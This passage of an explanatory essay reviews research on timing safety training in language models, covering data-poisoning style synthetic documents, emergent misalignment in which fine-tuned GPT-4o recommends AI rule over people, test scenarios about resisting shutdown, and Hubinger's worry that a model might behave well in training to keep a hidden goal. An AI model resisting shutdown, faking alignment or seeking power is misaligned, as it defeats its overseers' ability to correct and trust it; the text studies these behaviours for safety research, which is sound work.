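In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues had already compared five ways of teaching preferences during pretraining, using models with about 100 million weights. Conditional training usually worked best. It labels text by how well it matches human preferences, so that a user can later ask for the preferred kind. Models trained this way produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences only in fine-tuning. The study did not establish how the timing within pretraining matters.

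Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied that timing. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data of Maini and colleagues at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, the models saw only text that had scored as safe. These were the starting points that gave the safest models:

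| When tested | Ordinary generation | With SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| after pretraining | 20% or 60% | the start |
| after instruction training | 20% or 60% | the start |
| after harmless mathematics training | about 20% | the start |
| under attack with optimized strings of text | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary generation, delaying the safety data usually helped, even though models that started earlier saw more of it in total. If early learning were generally harder to undo, starting at the beginning should have worked best throughout. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety training may connect better with a model's other knowledge once that knowledge exists. This differs from entrenchment because knowledge learned before the disposition would protect it, whereas in entrenchment the protection comes from later learning that depends on it.

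An early start helped SafeBeam in most tests, probably because the method depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful content. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly after an early start, especially when the training included markers. Early training thus had a lasting effect on the models' representations but did not always make them behave more safely.

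Tice and colleagues studied larger models, with 6.9 billion weights, and a broader disposition. They suspected that a model learns how AI systems behave partly from what people write about AI, including stories about machines that deceive their makers. They pretrained four models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced difficult situations and chose either well or badly. Researchers used a similar method to implant false facts.

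The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to let its developers shut it down. Some scenarios matched topics in the synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks the researchers had held back.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, topics in the documents | Bad choices, held-back topics |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45% | 40% |
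| most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The good disposition therefore lasted, but the model trained on text about badly behaved AI lost its bad disposition and now made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model's familiarity with bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

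They also moved the synthetic documents to later points in training. Some models received them only in the last 50 billion tokens, and others only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which repeated earlier material. Before post-training, the later the documents came, the more they changed the models' choices. After post-training, models that had received documents about well-behaved AI throughout made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for those that received them only at the end. The second group was trained on about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

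Those figures may still show a small advantage for early training, but the difference in quantity could explain all of it. Per document, late training was much more effective. Adding documents about badly behaved AI late in training could also raise the rate of bad choices even after post-training, whereas adding them throughout had not. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much chance affected these results.

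### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of training can change a model's behavior far beyond the subject of that training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers recommended that AI should rule over people. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the examples said that the user needed insecure code for a computer security class.

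Researchers at OpenAI later looked for its cause with sparse autoencoders. They found features that correspond to kinds of character, including one that responds to the words of morally dubious people. This feature became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model made them less common. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

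A little training had a large effect in each direction, even though the intervention shows that many behaviours depend on this feature, which should make it deeply entrenched. This is probably because fine-tuning changed how active the feature was, but not what it represented. The parts of the network that use the feature could keep working as before and respond to the stronger signal. Similarly, moth fly embryos grew a second head when researchers injected *odd-paired* RNA into the rear of the egg.

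The ten-reader network is a simple model of this if we interpret its shared weight as the activity of such a feature. Suppose the shared weight starts at 0.9, all ten readers start at 1, and we train only output 1 to reverse its sign. The shared weight passes through zero and ends at about −0.95, so the nine untrained outputs reverse as well. If we then train output 1 back to its original value, the shared weight returns to about 0.95 and the other nine outputs regain their original signs, because their readers never changed.

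This comparison is an interpretation that no one has established for language models. It also depends on the starting values. If the reader for output 1 starts smaller than the shared weight, the nine outputs recover without ever settling on the wrong sign. But the comparison explains how the same dependence can make a change both broad and easy to reverse. It also predicts a narrower change if the fine-tuning data include other tasks that need the feature at its normal level.

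The feature was present before the harmful fine-tuning and probably remained, less active, after the repair, so the quick recovery does not show that the harmful disposition was removed. Pretraining on good examples does not seem to protect against this kind of change. Tice and colleagues report that documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, although their models' better choices survived harmless further training. A disposition can therefore be stable under one kind of later training and change easily under another.

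### Choosing when to intervene

Developers who want a lasting disposition have good reason to start before post-training, but these results give them little reason to start at the beginning of pretraining. A full pretraining run for one of the 6.9-billion-weight models took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 AI chips. Training on an extra billion tokens at the end achieved most of the benefit, and at the same rate would take about 36 hours, not counting the work of writing the documents. Models with the added documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

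One argument for intervening before post-training does not depend on entrenchment. Hubinger worried that a capable model might acquire an unwanted goal early in post-training, recognize that it is in training, and behave well in order to keep the goal. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that begins post-training close to the intended values would be less likely to acquire such a goal. They did not test this, and their models were too small to test it on. Their scenarios also offered only two choices, so the results do not show how a model would act over a long task.

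Filtering pretraining data is a less dependable way to create a good disposition. Removing most text about AI reduced bad choices, but adding good examples reduced them much more, even with the negative text left in. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, removing everything except the safest text made matters worse. A model needs some knowledge of harmful requests to recognize them. Filtering makes more sense for knowledge the model should not have at all, such as the details of how its developers monitor it.

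Once a disposition has formed, developers can change one behaviour and protect the others that share a feature with it by keeping those others in the training data with their present answers, as when nine readers held the shared weight in place. To change the shared feature itself, they would need examples from many of the behaviours that use it, with the new answers. Otherwise the training may adjust one reader and leave the feature unchanged.

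Retraining from scratch is the most expensive option, and the evidence so far rarely justifies it. The case for it would be stronger if a disposition kept returning after every attempt to change it, or if the early data had left out something the model could not learn later, as with the blurred photographs. Comparison with a retrained model would also test whether a disposition had been removed better than watching for the old behaviour to return. Researchers could pretrain one model without the disposition and remove it from another by fine-tuning, then give both the same mild training towards it. If the fine-tuned model acquired the disposition much faster, the fine-tuning had only masked it.
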